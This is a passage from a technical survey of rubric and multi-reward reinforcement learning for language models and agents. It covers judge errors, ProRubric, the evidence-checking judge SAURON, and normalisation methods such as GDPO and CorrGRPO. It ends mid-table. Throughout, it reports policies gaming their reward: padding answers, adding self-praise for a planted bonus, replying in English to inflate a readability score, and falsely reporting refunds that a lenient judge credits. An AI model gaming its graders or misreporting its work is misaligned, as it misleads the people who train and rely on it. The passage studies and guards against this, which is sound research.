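A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits something important. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions using rewards from one judge. They had a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, apply the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

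| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

As a judge, GPT-4o-mini was right about five times in six on the untrained model's medical answers, but by the end of training most of the new credit it gave was wrong. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy during training, when the policy learns to produce answers the judge wrongly accepts. On HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while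 the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising.

In 36% of the wrong credits, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35% it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted something related but different. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. The second criterion in the kettle rubric is open to the first kind of mistake because it asks for both an amount and an order number. It would be safer for the judge to check the two separately and for a program to give credit only if both are correct.

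Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's reward peaked.

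### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge doesn't make up for what the rubric omits. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, a panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when the panel used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

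Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The kettle rubric has the same imbalance, with 9 of its 10 points for things that should be present. But the evidence for this explanation is only a correlation, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up the criteria causes much of the problem.

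### Grouping criteria instead of adding them up

That paper trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and reported two HealthBench scores. Coverage measures performance on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness measures performance on physicians' criteria that were kept out of training, such as whether an urgent referral is clear or buried in text. With a weighted sum as the reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case.

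The incentive to exploit the judging model was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing alone changed it by about one point. Any company can test its own rubric with such edits without a training run.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets all the group's criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit regardless of what else the answer contains. The table compares ProRubric with other changes to the reward.

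| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the sum caused part of the loss. But the rest of the loss remained, and ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since a sum lets easy points make up for a missed decision, and a rubric that barely addresses padding lets the policy keep adding material.

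In medicine, asking the judge for one overall score can give the same benefit as ProRubric. In science, this recovered at most 3.2 points, against 7.5 for ProRubric. Training a model to imitate example answers to the same prompts did even better in medicine. The model reached 66.3 for appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but its score on a medical exam fell by 5.7 points.

In the kettle example, the refund could form one group and the four criteria about the reply another. Grouping alone doesn't help, because the false reply still scores 0.6 and the bare refund now scores 0.4. The scoring also needs a failure clause that cancels the second group's credit if the reply reports a payment that isn't in the records. The false reply then scores 0.

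Two other methods change how much each criterion counts. *CompoWorld* (2026) gives more weight to criteria that few attempts in the current group meet. If only one attempt in four makes the refund, the refund becomes worth more than the easier criteria. This can't help when every attempt fails to make the refund. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, using the same remaining criteria for all attempts at a task. Removing 30% to 50% worked best, and the trained models did better under a stronger judge on questions unlike those in training.

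### Which flaws a policy finds first

A flaw in a judge does no harm until the policy stumbles on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference. Some of these judges accept an answer that consists only of an opening brace. The researchers predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first from

exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

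In all 12 of the main runs with exploitation, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of them. Suppose the kettle judge always accepts an invented manager's approval, but the policy writes one in only 0.01% of replies. The judge accepts a false report of a refund 30% of the time, and the policy writes one in 2% of replies. The false report has 60 times the exposure, so the judge's acceptance of it is more urgent to fix.

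Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a trick the judge accepts is often the only success in its group and so has a large advantage. Fixing one flaw may just lead the policy to another. In four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, and each time the policy exploited a different one. However, the researchers had to teach the policy the patterns first. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model produced them only 19 times in 174,760 answers, and runs without this preparation showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

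In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a flaw into the judging. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain format. Keeping the two scores separate let the researchers see when the policy began optimizing for the bonus.

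This happened in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The policy found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. Self-praise appeared late but did the most harm on HealthBench, where the trained model scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect the start of exploitation from the training log, without access to the normal judge's separate score. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut that the policy may have learned, and searches for the step at which the shortcut became common. The best version detected all six cases, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined training steps in isolation, missed three of the six. A single self-congratulatory answer looks harmless on its own, so the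 change over time is the better clue. Each run had only one planted bias, and several natural ones at once would probably be harder to detect.

### A judge that checks the records

Judging an agent is harder than judging a single answer because the evidence may be anywhere in a long series of function calls. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 2,458 criteria. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria. The best judge scored 94.7% on research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens. On coding attempts, which averaged 49,400 tokens, the best judge scored 89.4%. People scored 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding attempts.

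The best judges are therefore about as accurate as people. But if a judge is right 90% of the time on each criterion and its errors are independent, it gets all five verdicts on the kettle rubric right only 59% of the time. On the coding attempts, judges were less accurate on criteria about tool use and company-style rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored only 72.1% on the tool-use criteria.

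Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, introduce SAURON, a judge that has to find evidence before it gives a verdict:

1. A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence.
2. An investigating model searches the final records and the log of the agent's actions. It proposes claims and gives the location of the evidence for each.
3. A separate check retrieves that evidence. A program compares exact values, and a model that sees only the claim and its evidence decides the rest.
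4. A criterion counts as met only if the checked claims support it.

The false kettle reply would fail the first criterion, however convincing it was, because the investigator would find no refund in the payment records.

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 criteria that people had labelled. Its F1 for identifying unmet criteria was 0.96. The next-best judge, Gandalf, which inspects the records but not the log, scored 0.92, and a judge that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65. A second test used attempts with planted faults, such as invented claims and changes that silently failed to save. SAURON caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean attempts. When the judge that had read only the response was also given the entire log, it caught 84% of the faults with 13% false alarms, so access to the log wasn't enough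 to match SAURON's accuracy.

Access to the log still matters most. Removing it lowered SAURON's F1 by 0.15, while removing the check on claims lowered F1 by only 0.03 and reduced the cost by 40%.

The full system cost $298 for the 100 tasks, or about $3 each. At that price, scoring the 7,200 attempts in ThinkingBox's training run would cost roughly $21,000. Sanayei and colleagues haven't yet used SAURON as a training reward. *Agent-R²* (2026), which trained an agent for office work, rejected an investigating judge as too inefficient for training and used one that scores the finished files in a single pass. A reasonable compromise is to train with a cheap judge and run an investigating one on a sample of attempts to estimate how often the cheap judge is wrong.

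### Reward models trained to judge agents

A developer can also train a model specifically for judging. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Agent-RRM, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads an agent's attempt and writes out its own reasoning, a critique and a score from 0 to 1. The agent's reward is 0.3 times this score, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. A wrong answer therefore always earns less than a correct one, but if every attempt in a group is wrong, Agent-RRM's score alone determines which attempts training encourages.

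On the text questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the score raised accuracy from 34.0% to 36.9%. These percentages fit a test of 103 questions, so the gain is only three questions. Accuracy reached 43.7% when the agent also read the critiques during training and tried again. On the search benchmark xbench, the score alone raised accuracy from 32% to 41%, and adding critiques raised it to 43%. Increasing the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 slightly lowered performance on the two benchmarks where this change was tested.

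### Are judges too exploitable to train on?

The argument against judging models is that training makes their rare mistakes common, and that a company should therefore train only on what a program can verify.

Many qualities a company cares about, such as how clearly the agent explains something, have no programmatic check. Without a judging model, training doesn't reward the agent for improving them.

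The best evidence for this reply comes from Mehta and colleagues' support agent. Its judge, which *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) identifies as GPT-5-mini, read only the agent's final response, which seems to encourage false reports. Yet the trained agent gained 7.4 points on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, where a program checks the final records, and 4.5 points on BFCL's parallel function calls. A policy that had only learned to exploit the judge's errors would be unlikely to improve on these tests. The agent also improved on unseen tasks, but a judge scored those too, so that improvement could partly reflect the judge's errors.

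Differences in training may explain why this run went better than the medical ones. It made one pass through 1,000 tasks, and experts had written narrow, factual criteria for each. Mahmoud and colleagues made five passes through more than 12,000 medical prompts. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) found that small judges with specific criteria gave better training signals than frontier judges with generic instructions.

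The objection is therefore convincing for weak judges, vague criteria and long training, but it doesn't justify avoiding judges altogether. A company should use judges for the qualities that only they can assess, and use a measure independent of the training judge to decide when to stop training.

### What to move from the judge to a program

Many criteria that developers give to judges are questions about records. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote checking programs for 33 desktop applications. The programs read saved files, settings and browser databases directly, and they agreed with people more often than a judging model did, especially when success depended on details that a screenshot doesn't show. To find bugs in the programs, the researchers ran an agent on about 15 fairly easy tasks per application, compared each program's verdicts with a judge's, and corrected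 the program where it was wrong.

Checking programs can be built from existing rubrics. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office work, a coding agent turned experts' rubrics into checking programs, and the experts inspected each rule. They also rewrote subjective criteria as observable properties. In training, this kind of rewriting can make a criterion too literal. If "apologizes sincerely" becomes "contains the word sorry", the policy will soon write "sorry" in every reply.

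| Part of the task | Program | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Amount, order and number of refunds | – |
| Company rules | Deadlines, limits and forbidden calls | Exceptions that require discretion |
| Facts in the reply | Whether amounts, dates and order numbers match the records | Whether the wording is misleading |
| Use of documents | Whether the cited passage exists and is current | Whether it supports the claim, unless an entailment model checks this |
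| Conversation | Length and number of questions | Whether the questions were sensible and the explanation clear |

*AgentLens* (2026) divides the work similarly for coding agents. A judge reviews the whole attempt, while programs check specific requirements, such as that the agent changed no files outside a permitted set.

In the kettle rubric, a program can check the refund, the amount and order number in the reply, and the arrival date, which together are worth 7 of the 10 points. The judging model then scores only whether the reply adequately explains the time limit and whether it advertises anything, so judging errors can change the reward by at most 0.3.

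Programs can also help improve the judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts with τ-bench's check of the database and has a model revise the rubric where the two disagree. Before training begins, a retailer could do the same with its refund tasks, then test which deliberately bad replies the judge still accepts, including polite reports of refunds that never happened.

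## Why one reward dominates a sum, and what normalising changes

Most developers combine the scores for the schema, the call, the documents and the customer's goal into one reward by giving each a weight and adding the weighted scores. The weights should express priorities, but training may not follow them. One component dominates when it determines most of the update to the policy, whatever its weight.

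One reward can dominate a sum because its scores span a wider range than the others, because it is easier to raise, or because it has a flaw that the policy can exploit. Rescaling the rewards corrects the difference in range, but it helps much less when one reward is easier to raise, and it can't fix a flawed reward.

### How spread becomes influence

Suppose the reward is R = w_1 r_1 + … + w_n r_n. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from R and divides by the group's standard deviation S. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the advantage splits into one part for each component:

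A = w_1 (r_1 − mean_1) / S + … + w_n (r_n − mean_n) / S

The typical size of part k is w_k σ_k / S, where σ_k is the standard deviation of component k within the group. S is the same for every part, so a component's influence is proportional to its weight times its standard deviation. If all the rollouts have the same score on a component, its standard deviation is zero and it has no influence, whatever its weight.

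In the kettle example, suppose the retailer adds two scores with equal weights. One is the verl version of ToolRL's score for the tool call, which runs from −3 to 3. The other is 1 if the documents support the message to the customer and 0 if they don't.

| Rollout | Call | Message | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right refund, faithful message | 3 | 1 | 4 | +1.15 |
| Right refund, unsupported promise | 3 | 0 | 3 | +0.82 |
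| Store credit, faithful message | −3 | 1 | −2 | −0.82 |
| Store credit, unsupported promise | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.15 |

The call contributes 0.99 to the size of each advantage and the message only 0.16, so the call has about six times the influence. Training makes the second rollout more likely, including its unsupported promise. A weight of 6 on the message would roughly balance the two scores in this group, but if all four messages had been faithful, no weight on the message would have made a difference.

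Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a more general version for very large groups. With the weights already included in the components, the correlation between component i and the advantage is

(σ_i² + X_i) / (σ σ_i)

where σ is the standard deviation of the total and X_i is the sum of component i's covariances with the others. If the components are uncorrelated, this is just σ_i / σ. A component that tends to rise with the others gains influence from them, and one that tends to fall when they rise loses influence.

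### Easy rewards and flawed ones

One reward can also dominate when all the rewards have the same range. Suppose the policy makes the right call in 1% of attempts and writes a short enough reply in 50%, with both scored 0 or 1. If rollouts are sampled in groups of eight, the length score varies within 99% of groups, but the call score varies within only 8%. In the other 92%, all eight rollouts get the same call score, so the call has no influence on training.

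In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 steps, the model earned nearly the full length reward, while its correctness fell. This happened with both GRPO and their own method, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. GDPO recovered better, scoring 29.4% on AIME competition problems against GRPO's 23.1%. Before this training, the model scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers were too long. To stop the early fall in correctness, the researchers had to change the length reward so that the model earned it only when its answer was correct.

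It isn't always obvious which reward is easier to learn. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on ToolRL's task. The correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and only then did the format reward begin to rise quickly, even though checking for markers sounds simpler than checking a function call. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward on this task, which probably held format back.

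Ichihara and colleagues trained translation models with rewards for accuracy and readability. The readability score for Japanese favours easy words, and a model trained with GRPO scored 0.99 for readability on one sentence by replying in English. For translation into Chinese, they tested two remedies on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model: normalising each reward before adding them, and a large penalty for output that isn't in Chinese. The table gives the share of outputs that were not in Chinese.

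| Training | Original reward | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% |
| Each reward normalised | 5.6% | 0.6% |

Normalising prevented most of the exploitation, because readability no longer outweighed accuracy. Repairing the reward worked better still, even with ordinary GRPO. A developer who finds a policy exploiting one component should therefore fix that component first.

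### How GRPO gives different results the same advantage

Adding the rewards before normalising also discards information. Liu, Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the rollouts' totals are 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation are both 1 and the advantages are again −1 and +1, so a rollout that passes both checks gets the same advantage as one that passes only one.

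| Totals | GRPO | Each reward normalised, then added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |

(The *GDPO* paper prints 0.7071 and 1.4142 where this table has 1 and 2, because it uses the sample standard deviation.)

With only two rollouts, the information lost by summing affects how much one task counts compared with another, since the better rollout still gets the positive advantage. Larger groups can also lose differences between rollouts of the same task. Suppose one rollout makes the right refund but adds an unsupported promise, two wrongly issue store credit but send a faithful message, and a fourth gets both the action and the message wrong. If each check scores 0 or 1, the totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO gives the first three rollouts the same advantage of +0.58. Normalising each reward before summing gives the refund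 +0.73 and the two store credits +0.42, because the right refund was the rarer success.

Normalising each reward separately doesn't recover every difference between rollouts. Liu, Dong and colleagues state that GDPO would produce nonzero advantages for three rollouts that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. With equal weights, however, the advantages would all be zero, because the two sets of scores are exact opposites and cancel once normalised. The policy can learn from such a group only if the two rewards have unequal weights or there is a third reward.

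### GDPO and MO-GRPO

GDPO computes the advantage in three steps:

1. For each reward, subtract its mean within the group and divide by its standard deviation within the group. A reward with no spread contributes zero.
2. Multiply each result by the reward's weight and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of tasks and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

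The last step stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. When Liu, Dong and colleagues left it out, training sometimes failed to converge.

The earlier method MO-GRPO consists of the first two steps, with equal weights. Ichihara and colleagues prove that if n rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√n with the advantage, whatever its original scale. Multiplying a raw reward by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten, so normalising cancels the change. With either method, weights therefore have an effect only if the developer applies them after normalising.

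In the kettle group from the first table, equal weights now give advantages of +2, 0, 0 and −2, before the batch step. The unsupported promise cancels the reward for the right refund, so that rollout gets the same advantage as store credit with a faithful message. The retailer would probably prefer the right refund. A weight of 2 on the call changes the advantages to +3, +1, −1 and −3, which puts the rollouts in a sensible order. Normalising gives the components equal influence, but the developer still has to decide whether they should have it.

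### Does GDPO improve tool calling?

Liu, Dong and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps using ToolRL's data and two rewards, with four rollouts per task. The table shows the models' BFCL results, averaged over five training runs. One variant of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
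| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

These accuracies are well below those Qian and colleagues reported for the same models, so the table is useful only for comparing its own rows. GDPO scored one to four points higher on both measures at both model sizes.

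The model trained without division scored 0% because it never learned the format, although its training reward suggests it learned to make correct calls about as well as with GDPO. The rewards' different ranges may explain this. In a group where half the calls are right and half are completely wrong, the correctness scores differ from their mean by 3. In a group where every call is right and half the outputs lack a marker, the format scores differ from their mean by 0.5. GRPO's division turns both into advantages of ±1. Without it, the first group counts six times as much, and 100 steps may be too few for the format reward to have any effect. Removing the division can be reasonable with a single reward, but it is risky when rewards have different ranges.

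Later comparisons of GRPO and GDPO by other groups are less favorable to GDPO. A comparison by He and colleagues used ToolRL's two rewards and a newer version of BFCL. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded correctness and length, added a format reward in a second set of runs, and tested on API-Bank. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) trained on part of BFCL and scored unseen tasks with partial credit. The table gives percentages, with the standard deviation between runs where it was above five points for either method.

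| Study | Model | Rewards | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | 2 | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | 51.5 (± 3.2) | 50.9 (± 6.4) |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | 2 | 61.2 | 61.6 |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 57.1 | 55.4 |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | 47.9 | 47.4 |
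| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3 | 47.8 (± 8.0) | 55.3 (± 2.6) |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | 3 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 56.9 | 60.7 |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3 | 39.7 (± 7.6) | 44.6 (± 1.2) |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4 | 51.9 | 51.6 |

With two rewards, GDPO did better than GRPO in two of six comparisons, and most of the differences are small enough to be chance. With three rewards, it did better in all four. Its two largest gains came where GRPO's results varied most from run to run, so part of GDPO's advantage may be that it avoids bad runs. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found modest gains for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, of 1.3 points on BFCL's older single-turn tasks and 2.3 on its live ones.

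### CorrGRPO changes the size of the update

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the summed reward and change only what they divide it by. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its components, including each component's covariance with itself, which is its variance. GRPO's formula is therefore the same as

A = (R − group mean) / √(sum of all covariances)

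A reward with a large range can account for almost all of that denominator. In one example with four rollouts and three rewards, the covariances add up to 15.55, and the variance of the third reward accounts for 14.17 of that, or 91.1%. The first two rewards are almost perfectly correlated (0.98), but their covariance is only 0.17 because their ranges are small.

CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation, which doesn't depend on scale:

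A = (R − group mean) / √(sum of all correlations)

In the example, the correlations add up to 5.39. The denominator falls from √15.55 = 3.94 to √5.39 = 2.32, so every advantage in the group becomes 1.7 times as large. The numerator is unchanged, and the third reward still determines most of it. Hu and colleagues show that each group's update changes in size but not direction. CorrGRPO can therefore make some tasks count more than others, but it can't stop one reward from outweighing the rest within a group. In the first kettle group, it would still encourage the unsupported promise.

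They tested it on ToolRL's data with separate rewards for function names, field names, values and format. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it scored slightly lower than GRPO on function names (95.07% against 97.65%) and field names (94.95% against 95.60%), but higher on values (82.14% against 76.91%) and on the share of completely correct answers (67.61% against 63.38%). On API-Bank, the model's average over the three levels was 54.41%, against 53.27% with GRPO, and two Qwen3 models gained 3.9 and 2.3 points.

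The gains on ToolRL's data are weak evidence. The percentages of completely correct answers are consistent with a test of 71 examples, which would mean that the 7B model got only three more right and each Qwen3 model only one more. API-Bank is larger, so its results are more informative.

With CorrGRPO, the model may fail to learn the correct format. When only one reward varies within a group, the correlations add up to 1, so CorrGRPO divides by 1. If that reward is format, the advantages are the same as in the GRPO variant that ended with 0% correct format. The reward ranges in Hu and colleagues' experiment are closer in size, which may prevent the problem, but the benchmark results don't score format separately.

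Hu and colleagues compared CorrGRPO only with GRPO on tool calling. On programming, they compared it with GDPO, and CorrGRPO's average over four tests was 1.0 to 2.6 points higher at all four model sizes. Using CorrGRPO's denominator in GDPO's batch step lowered that average from 48.88% to 48.21%. Ichihara and colleagues didn't test tool calling, but GDPO's results are indirect evidence for MO-GRPO because the two methods normalise each reward in the same way.

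### The price of normalising

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives rare results extra weight. Normalising each reward separately gives rare results extra weight in every component. Suppose seven of eight rollouts pass a check and one fails. The mean is 7/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8 = 0.33, so the failure has an advantage of −√7 = −2.65 (−2.47 with the sample standard deviation) and each pass has +0.38. In a group of 32 with one failure, the failure's advantage would be −5.57.

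This can reverse the retailer's priorities. Suppose four of eight rollouts make the right refund, and one of those four is the only rollout in the group to leave out a closing marker. It gets +1 for the refund and −2.65 for the missing marker, a total of −1.65. A rollout with the wrong refund and all its markers gets −1 + 0.38 = −0.62, so training would discourage it less than the one with the right refund. A weight above 1.51 on the refund reward would correct the order, but the weight needed changes from group to group.

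Unless the developer gives the checks different weights, the penalty for a failure depends only on how rare that failure is in the group. A large penalty is welcome for a rare forbidden payment, but an equally rare missing marker gets the same one.

Noise is a bigger problem, because a judging model rarely gives equally good replies exactly the same score, and normalising rescales its errors along with real differences. Here the judge scores four equally clear replies between 0.79 and 0.81.

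| Rollout | Payment | Clarity | Added first | Normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right refund | 1 | 0.79 | +1.73 | +0.32 |
| Store credit | 0 | 0.81 | −0.56 | +0.84 |
| Store credit | 0 | 0.80 | −0.59 | −0.58 |
| No payment | 0 | 0.80 | −0.59 | −0.58 |

The standard deviation of the clarity scores is only 0.007, so an error of 0.01 becomes 1.41 after normalising, and a wrong payment gets the highest advantage. He et al. construct a similar example, in which errors of 0.05 reverse the order of two rollouts. They also show that adding the rewards before normalising isn't always safe. If the more important reward has so far produced differences of only 0.03, errors of the same size in another reward can cancel them.

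*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a general form of the problem. When training divides by the standard deviation, the error in a task's estimated update has a lower bound that grows as the variance of the reward shrinks. Halving the standard deviation while the noise stays the same quadruples that bound. Ordinary GRPO also has this weakness when every component is nearly constant, but GDPO has it when just one component is, even if the others contain clear differences.

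Olaleye and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this happened in their own runs. Their length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 once a call had earned any credit for accuracy. When all four calls in a group earned some, GDPO would have given those small differences as much weight as large ones. They also point out that pass-or-fail rewards are much less vulnerable in small groups. With four rollouts, the sample standard deviation of such a reward is always 0.50 or 0.58 unless all the scores agree, so dividing by it scales the rewards in each group by almost the same amount.

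### Rewards that overlap or conflict

Normalising rewards to equal spread doesn't give them equal influence if two of them measure nearly the same thing. Suppose a developer normalises three rewards, two identical and one unrelated. Ichihara and colleagues' formula for correlated rewards gives each identical reward a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, and the unrelated one 0.45. An agent's rewards often overlap in this way, since a call that doesn't parse fails both the schema check and the correctness check.

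Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for overlap between rewards by transforming the normalised rewards so that they no longer correlate. With three or four rewards, this raised the training reward by almost 4% over GDPO but didn't improve accuracy on unseen tasks. The correction can also turn the lower-weighted of two rewards into a penalty. This happens when their correlation exceeds 2ab / (a² + b²), where a and b are their weights. In a mathematics run with weights of 1.0 and 0.3, that limit was 0.55 and the correlation began at about 0.98. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right format fell from 67% to 13%, while accuracy kept rising. Merging rewards that nearly duplicate each other is simpler and safer than transforming them.

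Conflicting rewards can instead cancel out. Ichihara and colleagues trained two models with a reward model that gives long answers higher scores and a second reward for matching the length of a reference text. GRPO improved the first score but worsened the second. MO-GRPO barely changed either score. The researchers consider this the right outcome, but a company might not, since the training produced little improvement.

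Liu, Liu and colleagues handle conflict between rewards by discarding any rollout that is above average on one and below average on another. With two rewards, this raised accuracy on API-Bank by 1.3 to 3.4 points over GDPO, but the results varied by 1.6 to 5 points between runs. In the kettle example, it would remove both the rollout with the right refund and an unsupported promise and the one with store credit and a faithful message, leaving only rollouts that were good on both rewards or bad on both.

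### Choosing a method

A developer should first measure each component's standard deviation within groups and multiply it by the component's weight. If the results don't match the intended priorities, and the components' ranges are known in advance, changing the weights or rescaling every component to between 0 and 1 may be enough. Ichihara and colleagues found that dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation, estimated before training, prevented exploitation nearly as well as MO-GRPO. But they warn that such estimates can be wrong for other data and make training unstable.

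GDPO suits three or more rewards that come from programmatic checks, especially if their ranges differ and a small model is giving erratic results. Its benefit with two rewards is doubtful. MO-GRPO makes sense mainly when the developer wants equal weights and doesn't know the scales of the reward models. CorrGRPO is worth trying when the balance between the rewards is already right, but there is still little evidence for it on tool calls.

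For a noisy judge, a fixed scale is safer than dividing by each group's standard deviation. Another option is to set a minimum for the divisor. With a minimum of 0.1, the judge's errors in the clarity example would count for 0.1 instead of 1.41, and the right refund would again have by far the highest advantage. Olaleye and colleagues also tried dividing by the standard deviation over the whole batch, which keeps small differences within a group small. With two rewards, this gave a slightly lower training reward than GDPO, and they haven't tested it by itself with more than two.

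Several newer methods adjust the weights during training. *DVAO* (2026) gives more weight to rewards with a high variance within the group, to suppress noise. If the weights are proportional to the standard deviation, this undoes the normalising, because multiplying a normalised score by the reward's standard deviation gives back the raw difference from the group mean. Another method, from He et al., weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean over the batch. This raised GDPO's accuracy by 0.2 points for the 1.5B model and 1.0 for the 3B model.

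Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of the possible reward that the policy already earns and γ sets the strength of the discount. With γ = 1, a format check that the policy passes 95% of the time keeps 5% of its weight. In mathematics, this method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. It would be a poor choice for a rule against forbidden payments, because an agent that obeys the rule 99% of the time would have only 1% of the original weight left to discourage the remaining violations.

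## Setting priorities with gates, penalties and schedules

Using weights to set priorities has little effect when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this on their mathematics task, where models learned to keep answers short before they learned to get them right. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GDPO, kept the weight on correctness at 1, and lowered the weight on length in steps. In a second set of runs, they gated the length reward, so that a short answer earned it only if the answer was also correct. The averages below cover five sets of problems, and "too long" means over 4,000 tokens.

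| Length reward | Weight | AIME accuracy | AIME too long | Average accuracy | Average too long |
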